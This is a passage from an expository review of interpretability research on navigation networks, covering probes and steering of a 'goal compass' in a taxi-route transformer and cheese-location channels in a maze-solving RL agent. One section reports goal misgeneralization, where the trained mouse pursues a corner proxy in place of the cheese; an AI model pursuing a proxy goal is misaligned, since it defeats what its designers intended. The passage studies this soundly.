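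That number depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we rescale the remainder to a unit vector, as the original implementation does, the edit gives 5 again. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because the output depends on only one line through the hidden space and both remainders lie on it. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the removal test works.

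Wu and colleagues also regard the GPT-2 evidence as weak, since the 46.7 per cent effect changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that moves the scores halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Either way, a bearing study can easily check its plane by also copying the whole layer from the same donor run. The plane is suspect if copying it changes the agent's direction but copying the whole layer doesn't. A plane fitted to bearings alone is also less likely to act through a silent pathway than one optimized to change the agent's moves, although it still could.

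### Edits that fail although the bearing matters

Ablation can miss a feature that the policy uses if the network holds a second copy of it. Suppose a layer encodes the bearing in two separate planes, and later layers add the two readouts. For a goal due east, each copy contributes (1, 0), which sum to (2, 0). Ablating one copy leaves (1, 0), which is half as long but points the same way, so a policy that uses only the angle will not change course. Steering that copy to "north" instead changes its contribution to (0, 1). The sum is then (1, 1), and the agent should head north-east. An agent that consistently turns only part of the way towards the set bearing may therefore have another copy.

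The researcher can look for a second copy of the bearing by ablating the first plane and fitting a new probe to what remains. If the bearing is still decodable, they can ablate the second plane as well and repeat the behavioural test. Other layers may also hold copies, or later layers may recompute the bearing from the positions of agent and goal, so the researcher may need to edit several layers. Makelov and colleagues mention that language models can also have backup components that become active only when something else is removed. A null result from one ablation is therefore weak evidence that a policy does not use the bearing.

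### Steering along a curve

Straight-line edits can also fail because natural activations follow a curve. The steering formula above moves the state around a circle as θ changes, but many studies add a multiple of a single direction, such as the north-south difference in means, which moves the state along a straight line. The midpoint of a line between two bearings 120° apart is only half as far from the centre as the circle is. For opposite bearings, the midpoint is the centre itself, where the plane encodes no bearing.

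The natural states may not form a circle. If they lie at a distance of 5 from the plane's origin for eastern goals but only 2 for northern ones, they form an ellipse, and steering to "north" at r = 5 pushes the state to 2.5 times its natural distance. The curve may also bend out of the plane.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fit such a curve directly. For weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve s(u) through the averages, where u is the position along the curve. To move from state h₀ at position u₀ to state h₁ at position u₁, they compared two paths, with t going from 0 to 1:

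straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁)

The model's top answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but often jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from those of the unedited model, summed along each path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 on the curve and 0.93 on the line. Across four tasks, the curve was about 2.8 times better.

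They also searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order. For weekdays, the resulting paths matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. This is better evidence than steering alone that the model's outputs depend on the curved arrangement, because the search did not start from the curve.

Two of their other tests are closer to navigation. In one, a language model read words generated by a random walk on a five-by-five grid. Steering its activations along a surface fitted to them changed the predicted column while leaving the row nearly constant, or the reverse. In the other, a network predicted video frames of a car in a valley. Steering its encoding of the car's position along a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars followed by a jump, while steering along the curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill.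 Both tests concern location, and neither network was choosing moves to reach a goal.

For a bearing, the equivalent experiment would group states by goal direction, fit a closed curve through the group averages and move around the curve in small steps. If an agent follows those edits but behaves erratically under straight-line edits, the straight-line edits took the wrong path, and their failure is little evidence about whether the policy uses the bearing.

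### Why the mapping has to stay simple

If curves are allowed, researchers still need to limit which mappings they use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that successful interventions are meaningless if any mapping is allowed.

Causal abstraction is a general way of matching networks to algorithms. The researcher writes down an algorithm, such as "compute the bearing, combine it with the walls, choose a move", and looks for an invertible mapping from a layer's activations to new coordinates, some of which stand for the bearing. The researcher then copies the bearing coordinates from one run to another, maps the result back into activations, and lets the network continue. The match succeeds if the network outputs whatever the algorithm would output after the same swap.

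Under the theorem's five assumptions, a perfect match always exists between the network and any algorithm that solves the task. The possible inputs must be countable, each layer must preserve all the information in the input, and each layer must have activations that lead to every possible output. The network must also solve the task and have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

For example, suppose a network chooses moves by spreading distances through a maze and never computes a bearing. If each layer preserves all the information about the maze, an unrestricted mapping can reconstruct the maze, calculate the bearing itself and label the result "the network's bearing". After a swap, the mapping can calculate which move the bearing algorithm would make and return activations that produce that move. The intervention then wrongly appears to confirm that the network computes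 a bearing.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this can happen in practice. They matched language models of 31 to 410 million parameters to a simple algorithm for completing sentences with names. A flexible non-linear mapping gave a nearly perfect match even in models with random weights. It also succeeded in the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. For the largest model, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only late in training, and their success roughly followed the model's improvement.

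Requiring the researcher's mapping to be linear thus limits how much of the algorithm it can supply. This restricts what counts as evidence and doesn't imply that networks must store bearings linearly. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more convincing but say they cannot formally justify the preference, partly because linear mappings sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model solved the task. The restriction also means that a policy may use a non-linear bearing code that linear tests will miss.

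Wurgaft and colleagues also use a non-linear mapping, but it is much less flexible. They fit a curve to average activations in a known order and do not adjust it to make steering succeed, so the mapping can add little computation of its own. As with probes, a non-linear mapping is easier to trust if it has few adjustable parameters, fails on an untrained network and works in cases it was not fitted to. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mapping failed when they trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. The corresponding test for a navigation agent would use unseen mazes and goals.

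### From decodable to general

The evidence for a goal-direction feature can be graded as follows.

| Grade | What the researcher has shown | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A linear probe recovers the bearing in new layouts with new goals, and beats probes that receive only position and action | The bearing may come almost directly from the input, and the policy may ignore it |
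| Computed | The same probe does worse on the inputs and on an untrained network, and the readout's length doesn't grow with distance | The policy may still ignore it |
| Influential | Editing the plane changes behaviour more than comparable edits elsewhere | The plane may hold the route or next action, or the edit may activate a silent pathway |
| Used | At natural strength, the agent follows the set bearing, responds to walls as a bearing code predicts and keeps its other abilities. Swaps between runs with equal bearings but different routes change nothing | The result may depend on the layouts tested |
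| General | With the plane and strength fixed in advance, the edits work in unseen layouts and at unseen bearings, and the whole procedure works on retrained networks | Untested conditions may differ |

A bearing can count as "used" without counting as "computed". For example, a PointGoal robot may rely heavily on a bearing it receives from its sensors and so does not have to infer. The full claim, that a trained agent represents goal direction as an intermediate linear feature, requires the bearing to be computed, used and general.

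Even the highest grade applies to a limited range of conditions. Liu and Chen specify the physical states, the types and sizes of edit, and the moments in a run that their claims cover. A navigation study should likewise name the mazes, bearings and stages of the journey for which its edits worked.

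## A goal compass in a transformer trained on taxi rides

The taxi transformer provides the most direct evidence that a trained navigator uses a goal bearing. Beckmann and colleagues found a plane in its activations that encodes the bearing from the taxi to its destination, and they call this plane a goal compass. When they set the bearing in this plane to a chosen direction, the taxi drove roughly that way. When they removed the plane, the taxi kept to legal streets but usually missed distant destinations.

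### Random walks through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built the model in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to test whether a network could learn a city's map from sequences of turns. They represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, with each segment labelled with one of eight compass directions. Half of the intersections have two exits or fewer.

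Each training ride was a random walk that started at a random intersection, had a length between 3 and 100, and took each move at random from the streets available. The place where the walk ended was then put at the front of the sequence as the "destination", so none of the moves were chosen to reach it.

The network uses the GPT-2 architecture, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. It learned to predict the next symbol in 91 million such walks, seeing each walk once, and received no reward for arriving or for taking a short route. Since every training walk ends at its listed destination, a network that imitates the walks well will usually arrive too.

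### Why prediction calls for a direction

A random walker has no goal, but if we know where a walk ended, moves toward that place become more likely in hindsight. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) works out how much more likely for a walker on an open grid that must reach a fixed endpoint after a fixed number of moves. Let (d_x, d_y) be the displacement to the endpoint, let τ be the number of moves left, and define

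a = (d_x + d_y)/τ

b = (d_x − d_y)/τ

The probabilities of the next move are then

east: (1 + a)(1 + b)/4

north: (1 + a)(1 − b)/4

west: (1 − a)(1 − b)/4

south: (1 − a)(1 + b)/4

The formula works because each move raises or lowers x + y by one and, independently, raises or lowers x − y by one. To finish on time, a fraction (1 + a)/2 of the remaining moves must raise x + y. Every order of these increases and decreases is equally likely, so the next move raises x + y with that same probability. The same argument applies to x − y.

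If the endpoint is three squares east and nine moves remain, the next move is east with probability 44 per cent, north or south with 22 per cent each, and west with 11 per cent. With 49 moves left, the probability of east falls to 28 per cent and that of west rises to 22 per cent.

So a network can need the direction to a destination just to predict well. The formula doesn't apply exactly to the taxi, because Manhattan isn't an open grid and the taxi's input doesn't include the length of the walk. The formula also contains the whole displacement, divided by the time left, which suggests that a good predictor would store distance as well as direction.

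### Fitting the compass

While exploring the model with a sparse autoencoder, Beckmann and colleagues first noticed features that responded to goal bearing. To isolate the compass, they used 6,000 training rides to fit the plane described earlier from the average activations in 16 bins of goal bearing. The median error on 3,000 held-out rides was lowest at layer 16, where it was 18.1°, compared with 90° for guessing.

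The plane probably combines information about the taxi's position and the destination's, because the destination's location on the island would not be enough to decode the bearing this well. The map covers all of Manhattan, but half of the held-out rides started within about nine moves of their destination. Knowing that a destination is in Harlem doesn't tell you whether it is north or south of a taxi a few blocks away.

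For the reasons given earlier, a median error of 18.1° can't show whether the plane encodes bearing or displacement, or whether the code is continuous. Beckmann and colleagues don't report how the readout's length changes with distance.

### Steering the taxi

To test steering, Beckmann and colleagues tried 16 target bearings with each of 100 pairs of starting points and destinations. Before each move, they removed the existing component in the compass plane at layer 15 and added one for the target bearing. The taxi followed the model's top choice for up to 12 legal moves, while the prompt still named the original destination.

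The scored runs were the 1,460 that lasted at least two moves and ended away from the start. The direction from start to end differed from the target direction by a median of 18.1° and a mean of 24.5°. The median happens to match the decoding error, which is a different measure. The taxi followed the target direction most closely along Manhattan's long axis. The streets allowed smaller errors, since the best endpoint reachable in exactly 12 legal moves was off by a median of only 1.0°.

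The main weakness of this test is the size of the edit. The added vector was as long as the rest of the layer's activations combined. That is probably much longer than the compass component in an unedited ride, though Beckmann and colleagues don't report that component's length. When they tried a vector a quarter as long in a smaller test with two bearings, north-east and south-west, the average cosine between the taxi's direction and the target fell from 0.92 to 0.83. The effect therefore doesn't require the full-size edit. But the rides they chose to illustrate steering used a vector 16 times as long as the rest of the activations.

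### Removing the compass

Removing the plane avoids this problem because it doesn't require choosing a strength. Beckmann and colleagues removed it at layer 18, then sampled up to 128 moves per ride from the model's probabilities. A ride counted as a success if it passed through the destination.

| Shortest route to the destination | Rides | Unedited | Compass removed | Random plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
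| 3–6 moves | 31 | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| 7–11 moves | 50 | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| 12–17 moves | 115 | 99% | 38% | 98% |
| 18–32 moves | 466 | 94% | 23% | 94% |

Removing the compass left at least 99.5 per cent of moves legal at every distance. A taxi wandering the streets will sometimes reach a nearby destination by luck, which probably explains why removal lowered the success rate less on short trips. Some of the remaining successes may also come from another copy of the bearing, or from later layers that recompute it.

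The random plane is a weak control because it contains very little of the activations' variation. The legal moves are better evidence that the edit didn't damage the network generally.

The effect on single moves was smaller. In 2,500 prompts that gave only an origin and a destination, removing the compass changed the highest-ranked legal move 33.0 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for removing a random plane. Many intersections have only one or two exits, so even a random choice would often match the original move. With two exits, it would match half the time.

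### How legal moves and position come in

The model gets the streets that leave each intersection from its position code, since a bearing doesn't contain that information. In this code, each intersection has its own feature, the difference in means described earlier. Beckmann and colleagues applied the model's output layer directly to these features, a technique called the logit lens, to see which moves each one promotes. At layer 31, this recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4 per cent of intersections.

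Logits are the scores that a network converts into probabilities. At layer 32, the intersection features gave legal moves logits of about +12 and illegal moves logits of about −4. All else being equal, this gap of 16 makes a legal move roughly nine million times as probable as an illegal one.

The compass has a much weaker effect. Beckmann and colleagues compared the model's outputs with the compass set toward the destination and away from it. Among legal moves, setting it toward the destination raised the logits of moves in that direction by 1.94 relative to moves away from it, which multiplies their relative probability by about seven. The same comparison for the intersection features gave only 0.11, so they contribute almost nothing to the choice of direction.

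For example, suppose the destination is due north but only an eastward and a southward street leave the intersection. If the compass adds half of 1.94 to "north" and subtracts half from "south", the logits are about −3 for north, 12 for east and 11 for south. The taxi goes east 73 per cent of the time, south 27 per cent, and almost never tries to go north. (This is only an illustration, because the measurements come from different layers and the compass edit was large.)

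The position code also has to supply the taxi's current position, from which the bearing is measured, since the input contains no coordinates. The model tracks the taxi by updating its recent positions. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, removing position information from all earlier steps cut the accuracy of reading the current intersection from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Keeping the last six positions restored it to 91.7 per cent. Removing the features for the earlier moves had little effect, which suggests that the model does not add up the whole ride from the beginning each time.

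In the intersection-swapping experiment, changing the encoded position at layer 11 changed the next move to one that suited the new intersection. This is consistent with later layers computing a direction from the edited position. However, both intersections were one move from the destination, closer than any state used to fit the compass. A more direct test would edit the layer 11 position in a longer ride and check whether the compass at layer 16 shifts to the new bearing.

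Two other features also affect the ride. One detects arrival, which the compass can't do because there is no bearing to a place the taxi has already reached. Adding this feature far from the destination made "end" the model's top choice in 98.3 per cent of states. The other controls how much the taxi wanders. Unedited rides that ended at their destination averaged 3.72 times the length of the shortest route, and shifting the activations along this second feature cut the ratio to 1.26. The compass therefore biases a wandering route toward the destination, while the second feature affects how directly the taxi goes there.

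### Compasses in models with weak maps

Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, and on noisy shortest paths that mimic traffic. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues later trained two narrower models on the random walks (*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, 2025). One of them also learned to predict its own next internal state from its current one and the next move, an objective called NextLat. Beckmann and colleagues repeated their measurements on all five models.

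| Training data | Compass steering error | Best layer for steering | Intersections read reliably | Exact legal moves recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 25.8° | 12 of 12 | 12.7% | 18.1% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 23.2° | 47 of 48 | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Random walks, large model | 18.1° | 15 of 48 | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Random walks, small model | 17.3° | 43 of 48 | 99.7% | 96.9% |
| Random walks, small model with NextLat | 17.6° | 37 of 48 | 99.9% | 99.0% |

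An intersection counts as reliably read if the method identifies it in at least 90 per cent of held-out states. By that measure, the models trained on shortest paths have poor maps, yet steering their compasses works almost as well. This may be partly because a rough position is enough to work out the bearing to a distant destination. Their position codes may also be better than they appear in the table, because Vafa and colleagues used a trained linear probe instead of averages and could identify the current intersection from the last layer of both models with over 90 per cent accuracy.

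The best layer for steering differs between the models in the table, which complicates this comparison. In the two shortest-path models, steering worked best at or near the final layer, where the activations are about to become scores for moves named "N", "NE" and so on. An edit there could push the taxi north simply by raising the score for "N". The low error in these models is therefore weaker evidence that they compute a bearing as an intermediate step than the result at layer 15 of the large random-walk model, where 33 layers remain to combine the edited compass with the legal moves. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the small random-walk models.

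Beckmann and colleagues also retrained the small random-walk model and measured it during training. The compass error was 86.9° after 50 training updates, 32.9° after 700 and 20.5° after 3,000, close to the final 18.3° at 300,000. After 3,000 updates, the method could reliably read only 21.8 per cent of intersections, although it recovered the exact legal moves for 98 per cent of them. The model thus learned a usable compass and the legal exits well before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. These results come from a single run. The compass was measured at layer 43, so part of the early improvement could reflect the model learning what its move symbols mean.

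### The dispute over the map

Vafa and colleagues had judged the large random-walk model much less favourably. Nearly all its next moves were legal, but they argued that this is a weak test, because a model can choose legal moves without keeping track of where it is. They instead checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. It passed in only half of the cases.

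They also tried to reconstruct the map implied by the model's rides. The result contained streets with impossible orientations and many flyovers. To see whether occasional errors could explain this, they took valid rides and randomly relabelled moves at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from these corrupted rides looked much more like Manhattan than the model's map did, so they concluded that the model's underlying map was incoherent.

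Beckmann and colleagues reply that the model has a good map but sometimes misidentifies its location on it. The features for 4,516 intersections overlap heavily, with 90 per cent of their variation in 244 dimensions. When the signal for the true intersection weakens, the feature for another can become the strongest, and the legal-move mechanism then promotes moves that are legal there. These moves are usually legal at the true intersection too, because intersections with the same exits have similar features.

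The reconstruction test made such errors more likely. Its destinations were a median of 32 moves from the start, compared with nine in the training distribution. Rides that were still at least 20 moves from the destination after 60 or more moves made up 0.1 per cent of held-out rides from the training distribution and 5.4 per cent of the test rides, but 57.4 per cent of the rides that left the map.

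The best support for the reply comes from an experiment in which Beckmann and colleagues corrected the model's activations by adding the correct intersection's feature after every move. The share of rides that stayed on the map rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the score on the two-routes test rose from 0.524 to 0.691. They also inspected 146 pairs of routes and found that the model encoded the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes in all of them, including the 94 that failed. The failures arose during the continuations, which were more error-prone when the destination was farther away.

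This reply changes the explanation of the failures but doesn't overturn the behavioural result. Vafa and colleagues define recovering a map as accepting exactly the sequences of moves that the real streets allow, and the model still fails that test. Even with its position reinforced, it completed only 71.9 per cent of rides in which a detour rule often forced it to take its least-preferred legal move. The relabelling control doesn't rule out the new explanation, because if the model confuses one intersection with another, its errors will fit the streets at the other intersection, and random relabelling wouldn't reproduce that pattern.

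Neither position settles whether the compass works, since most of these tests measure whether moves are legal. The compasses in the shortest-path models can be steered, but they are of little use when the models keep choosing streets that don't exist. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of moves with random legal ones, only 8 per cent of rides remained valid for the shortest-path model and 3 per cent for the noisy one.

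### What long walls would show

Bearing and route direction are hard to tell apart in Manhattan. The 1.0° figure from the steering test means that a taxi can travel in almost any direction over 12 moves, so the shortest route usually starts roughly toward the destination. Beckmann and colleagues would probably have found a similar plane if they had sorted their rides by route direction instead of bearing.

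The model contains some of what it would need to plan a route. Linear probes on ordinary ride states identified which intersection a given legal move would lead to in 89.2 per cent of cases, including at intersections left out of the fitting. But this doesn't show that the model looks ahead along several streets to choose a route, and the compass and the legal-move mechanism together may be enough to navigate Manhattan.

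These two mechanisms wouldn't be enough in the earlier grid with a wall between the agent at (2, 1) and the goal at (5, 1). Moving east is illegal, and north and south are both 90° from the bearing, so neither mechanism favours the side with the opening. If the opening is at y = 4 and nine moves remain, every walk that arrives on time must start north, whereas the open-grid formula gives east as the most likely move. A network trained to predict such walks would have to learn something about the route.

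It might do so by correcting the bearing in later layers or by encoding the route direction in the compass itself. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* weakly suggests later correction. Its transformers encoded the walker's position in much the same way with and without obstacles, and the differences between them grew in the later computation that produced the next move. But only four squares were blocked, and because the endpoint stayed fixed during training, the results can't show whether the networks encoded position or displacement to the goal.

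A better experiment would train the taxi model on a city divided by a river with a few bridges. The researcher would choose two rides that start on the same bank and have destinations due east across the river, one with its nearest bridge to the north and the other with its nearest bridge to the south. If the compass plane represents the bearing to the destination, copying it from one ride to the other should change nothing. If it represents the direction of the route, the taxi should set off toward the wrong bridge.

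A test on the existing model would take less work. One-way streets sometimes force a taxi to start by driving away from its destination. A researcher could collect held-out states where this happens and check whether the angle in the compass plane is closer to the bearing of the destination or to the direction of the first step on the shortest route.

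## Goal location and route direction in a maze-solving network

The cheese-seeking mouse runs through mazes with long detours that Manhattan lacks, so the mouse's network is a better place to look for a difference between bearing and route. Researchers have examined the network at two depths. About halfway through, they found maps of the cheese's location, and near the output, they found signals for which way to step next. Nobody has shown that the network computes the straight-line bearing to the cheese between those depths.

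### Why the mouse heads for the corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the network to study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. A mouse that finds its way through an unfamiliar maze to an empty corner, running past the cheese, has misgeneralized its goal, whereas one that gets stuck has simply failed to generalize. Under their formal definition, goal misgeneralization occurs if the mouse earns little reward in the new environment but its path is more probable if the policy is optimizing some reward than if the policy is arbitrary and unoptimized.

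When the cheese was always on the corner square during training, the mouse later ran to the corner no matter where the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained further networks with the cheese placed at random in larger and larger regions around the corner. These mice were better at finding cheese in fully random mazes, but they kept using the corner as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues call this a location proxy. They also describe a directional proxy in the platform game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level and the agent learned to move right.

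Mini and colleagues studied the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 region. A mouse trained with the cheese always in the same square can earn full reward without locating it, but this mouse still had to find the cheese after reaching the region. Representing the cheese's location would therefore have helped the network, at least near the corner. The mouse started every maze at the bottom left, so a general tendency to go up and right would have taken it most of the way.

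The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of 5,239 test mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner, despite its habit of heading for the corner. It reached the cheese more often when the cheese was close to the corner, or close to the decision square in steps or in a straight line. A regression on these three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy.

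The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because only the number of steps should matter to a mouse that collects its reward as soon as possible, but the evidence for it is weak. The regression is still 81.7 per cent accurate without that distance, and the two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated (0.886). When Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, a shorter straight-line distance made success more likely in nine, had no effect in three and made it less likely in one. The effect, if real, still concerns distance rather than direction.

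### Eleven maps of the cheese

The layer about halfway through the network consists of 128 grids, called channels. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels on mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 whose pattern of values moved with the cheese. Channel 55, for instance, has positive values where the cheese is and mostly negative values elsewhere.

They tested these channels by replacing the activations of all 11 with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place.

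The channels could pass the cheese's location to the rest of the network and still score only 40 per cent, because moving the cheese doesn't always change the right move at a given junction. The mouse also often ignores real cheese that lies far from the corner. It did the same under resampling, usually going to the top right even when the recorded cheese was at the bottom right. The 11 per cent is harder to explain by the cheese's location alone, and suggests that the channels also carry something else.

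A second measure gave a weaker result. For 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square and repeated the test on 11 other channels chosen at random.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As predicted, only the cheese channels depend on where the recorded cheese was, but the difference is small. The average over all squares includes many corridors where the mouse has little to decide, which probably makes the effect look smaller. The cheese channels also changed behaviour more than the random ones when the cheese stayed in the same place. Mini and colleagues suspect they picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's moves.

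The way Mini and colleagues ran this test helps distinguish a location from a bearing. They report that they recorded the other maze once and used that recording for every square where the mouse could stand. A bearing or displacement changes as the mouse moves, so a recording made with the mouse on one square would give the wrong direction from most others. In the mazes they plotted, behaviour hardly changed as long as the cheese was in the same place. This fits a code for the cheese's position in the picture, regardless of where the mouse is.

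The architecture supports the same conclusion. A convolutional layer passes information only between nearby positions, and this network has no layer connecting all positions until near the end. At the depth of the cheese channels, cheese in one corner of the picture can affect only part of each grid. If the mouse is in the opposite corner, no single activation in the layer can depend on both the mouse and the cheese. The network therefore can't yet have computed the bearing between two such distant positions, which takes a non-linear step, although a linear probe might still recover the displacement.

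When the mouse and cheese are closer together, the network may already have begun comparing their positions by this layer. In a later study of the same network, linear probes with access to 10,000 of the layer's activations explained 98 per cent of the variance in the straight-line distance between the two. The mazes were empty and measured 15 by 15 squares, so they filled only part of the network's input image. The probes weren't trained to predict direction, and the study left to future work a test of whether editing a distance feature would change the mouse's behaviour.

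### One edited activation

Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and kept it there while the mouse moved. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze matching the activation's position, as expected of an edit that sets a location rather than a bearing.

To measure how well the edit works, they calculated the probability that the mouse takes the shortest path to the target without a single wrong action, and adjusted it for the length of the path:

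P = [π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1})]^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps, and π(a | s) is the probability that the edited policy takes action a in state s. P is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so it can be compared between long and short paths. In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647 over all possible targets. Setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 raised the average to 0.695.

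These are probabilities per step. A ten-step path with a mean of 0.647 has a 1.3 per cent chance of being followed exactly, and one with a mean of 0.695 has a 2.6 per cent chance. The measure is strict, though, because any pause or wrong turn counts as a failure, even if the mouse eventually arrives.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also register the cheese in ways that the 11 channels don't cover. The edits raised the probability of reaching a target at every distance from the path to the top-right corner, but they worked less well at greater distances. The edited mouse evidently still tends to head for that corner. In reply to a reader, Mini and colleagues gave an off-the-cuff estimate of 50 per cent success for targets at the top left and about 14 per cent for those at the bottom right.

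### The cheese and top-right vectors

Before they found the 11 channels, the researchers tried a cruder edit at the same layer. They ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, keeping the mouse at its starting square, and subtracted the activations without cheese from the activations with it. They called the result the cheese vector.

Subtracting this vector at the starting square just restores the activations of the maze without cheese:

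h_cheese − (h_cheese − h_none) = h_none

This no longer holds exactly once the mouse moves, but in 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that the edit still greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size to the layer made the policy somewhat incoherent instead.

Adding the cheese vector had no effect on cheese-seeking. One explanation is that the vector encodes the presence of cheese in one part of the image. Subtracting it would remove that information before it reaches later layers, while adding it would only repeat information already present. This would also explain why a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. The explanation is incomplete, because in a few mazes the edited mouse behaved differently from a mouse in a maze without cheese.

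The top-right vector came from a different pair of mazes. Mini and colleagues altered a maze's walls so that the mouse could reach the extreme top-right square, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to do so. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

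The results suggest that these two vectors encode the presence of something at a place, such as cheese or an open path. Neither behaves like an axis of a cosine-sine plane for direction, in which adding and subtracting a vector for "north-east" should push the mouse in opposite directions. The researchers weren't looking for such a plane, so their results don't rule one out elsewhere in the network.

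### A late signal for "up"

Another researcher started at the other end of the network, with the last convolutional layer. To find activations that affect the choice of move, the researcher built two mazes that differed by one wall. The path to the cheese began upwards in the first maze and to the right in the second.

Channel 121 stood out because its activations summed to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. Only a wall had moved, so the goal bearing can't account for the difference. In rotated copies of the pair, the sum was again high (35.3) only where the path began upwards. In random mazes of several sizes, the path to the cheese also tended to lead up when the sum was high.

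Channel 73 does the same for "right", and other channels seem to signal "down", "left" or a pair of directions such as "down or left". The researcher checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes. This looks a little like the format described earlier, with separate features for up, down, left and right, except that these features follow the route and several channels represent each direction.

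To test whether channel 121 influences the mouse, the researcher set the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so it rarely needs to go up to reach the cheese, and a signal for "up" should mostly mislead it. With the channel set to zero, the mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of the mazes, compared with 40 per cent without the edit. The edit turned failure into success in 15.7 per cent of the mazes and success into failure in 3.5 per cent.

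Zero is a normal value for this channel, so the edit probably didn't put the network in a strange state. A control that zeroed other channels would strengthen the result, since anything that weakens the pull towards the top right might help in these mazes.

### Route direction or next action?

When the cheese is in the region where it lay during training and channel 73 has a high value, the path to the cheese starts to the right, the path to the corner usually does too, and the mouse goes right. When the cheese is elsewhere, these three don't have to occur together. The researcher selected decision squares where the sum for channel 73 was above 30.

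| With channel 73 high | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The path to the cheese starts to the right | 98% | 33% |
| The mouse goes right | 98% | 98% |

Outside the training region, the channel predicts the mouse's move much better than it predicts the way to the cheese. In the other 67 per cent of those cases, going right led to the top-right corner. Similarly, when channel 121's sum was high, the mouse went up about 95 per cent of the time, usually away from the cheese.

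We could still call this a route direction, if we mean the route to whichever target the mouse is about to pursue, or the channel could be a score for the action itself. Its position in the network favours the action score, because only two fully connected layers separate it from the output. But the final layers combine many such signals. When the researcher zeroed 16 important channels at once in one maze, many action probabilities changed, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese, so each channel is at most one contribution to the choice.

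More data from this mouse would not easily show whether the network represents the route's direction or the next action, because each action is a move in a fixed direction. Whenever the route starts upwards, the correct action is to move up. The two could be separated in an agent that had to turn before stepping forward, because its next action would also depend on which way it was facing.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how the network turns the cheese's location, which it represents halfway through, into something close to a chosen move by the end of its convolutional layers. It has only 15 convolutional layers, so it can't be spreading distances one square per layer along the longest paths in a 25-by-25 maze. It must use some shortcut, which could include a bearing to the cheese. A researcher could test this by fitting a bearing probe at each layer between those two points and checking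 whether the readout stays the same when one wall moves.

### Forecasts of what the network would contain

Before the team published these results, Alex Turner, who supervised the project and posts as TurnTrout, invited readers to forecast them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. One question was whether linear probes halfway through the network would recover the cheese's coordinates with more than 70 per cent accuracy. Three readers put the probability at 60, 70 and 60 per cent. The published paper relies on visible maps and edits instead of that probe, but the cheese channels make it likely that the probe would exceed 70 per cent.

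The readers were more doubtful about editing. Turner asked whether the team could easily steer the mouse to a range of destinations in at least 75 per cent of mazes by changing no more than 0.01 per cent of activations, or about three in the layer they edited. The same readers gave this a 15, 35 and 10 per cent chance. The single-activation edit came closer than those estimates implied, but it doesn't clearly meet the standard because it had trouble with the bottom right.

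The three readers also guessed at the algorithm. One proposed that the network divides the maze into patches, finds which points on the edge of each patch connect, and merges the patches into larger ones. Another expected something like diffusion outwards from the cheese and the mouse, combined with a tendency to go to the top right. The third suggested that many filters each detect a particular offset between the mouse and the corner where the cheese usually is, and push the mouse in that direction.

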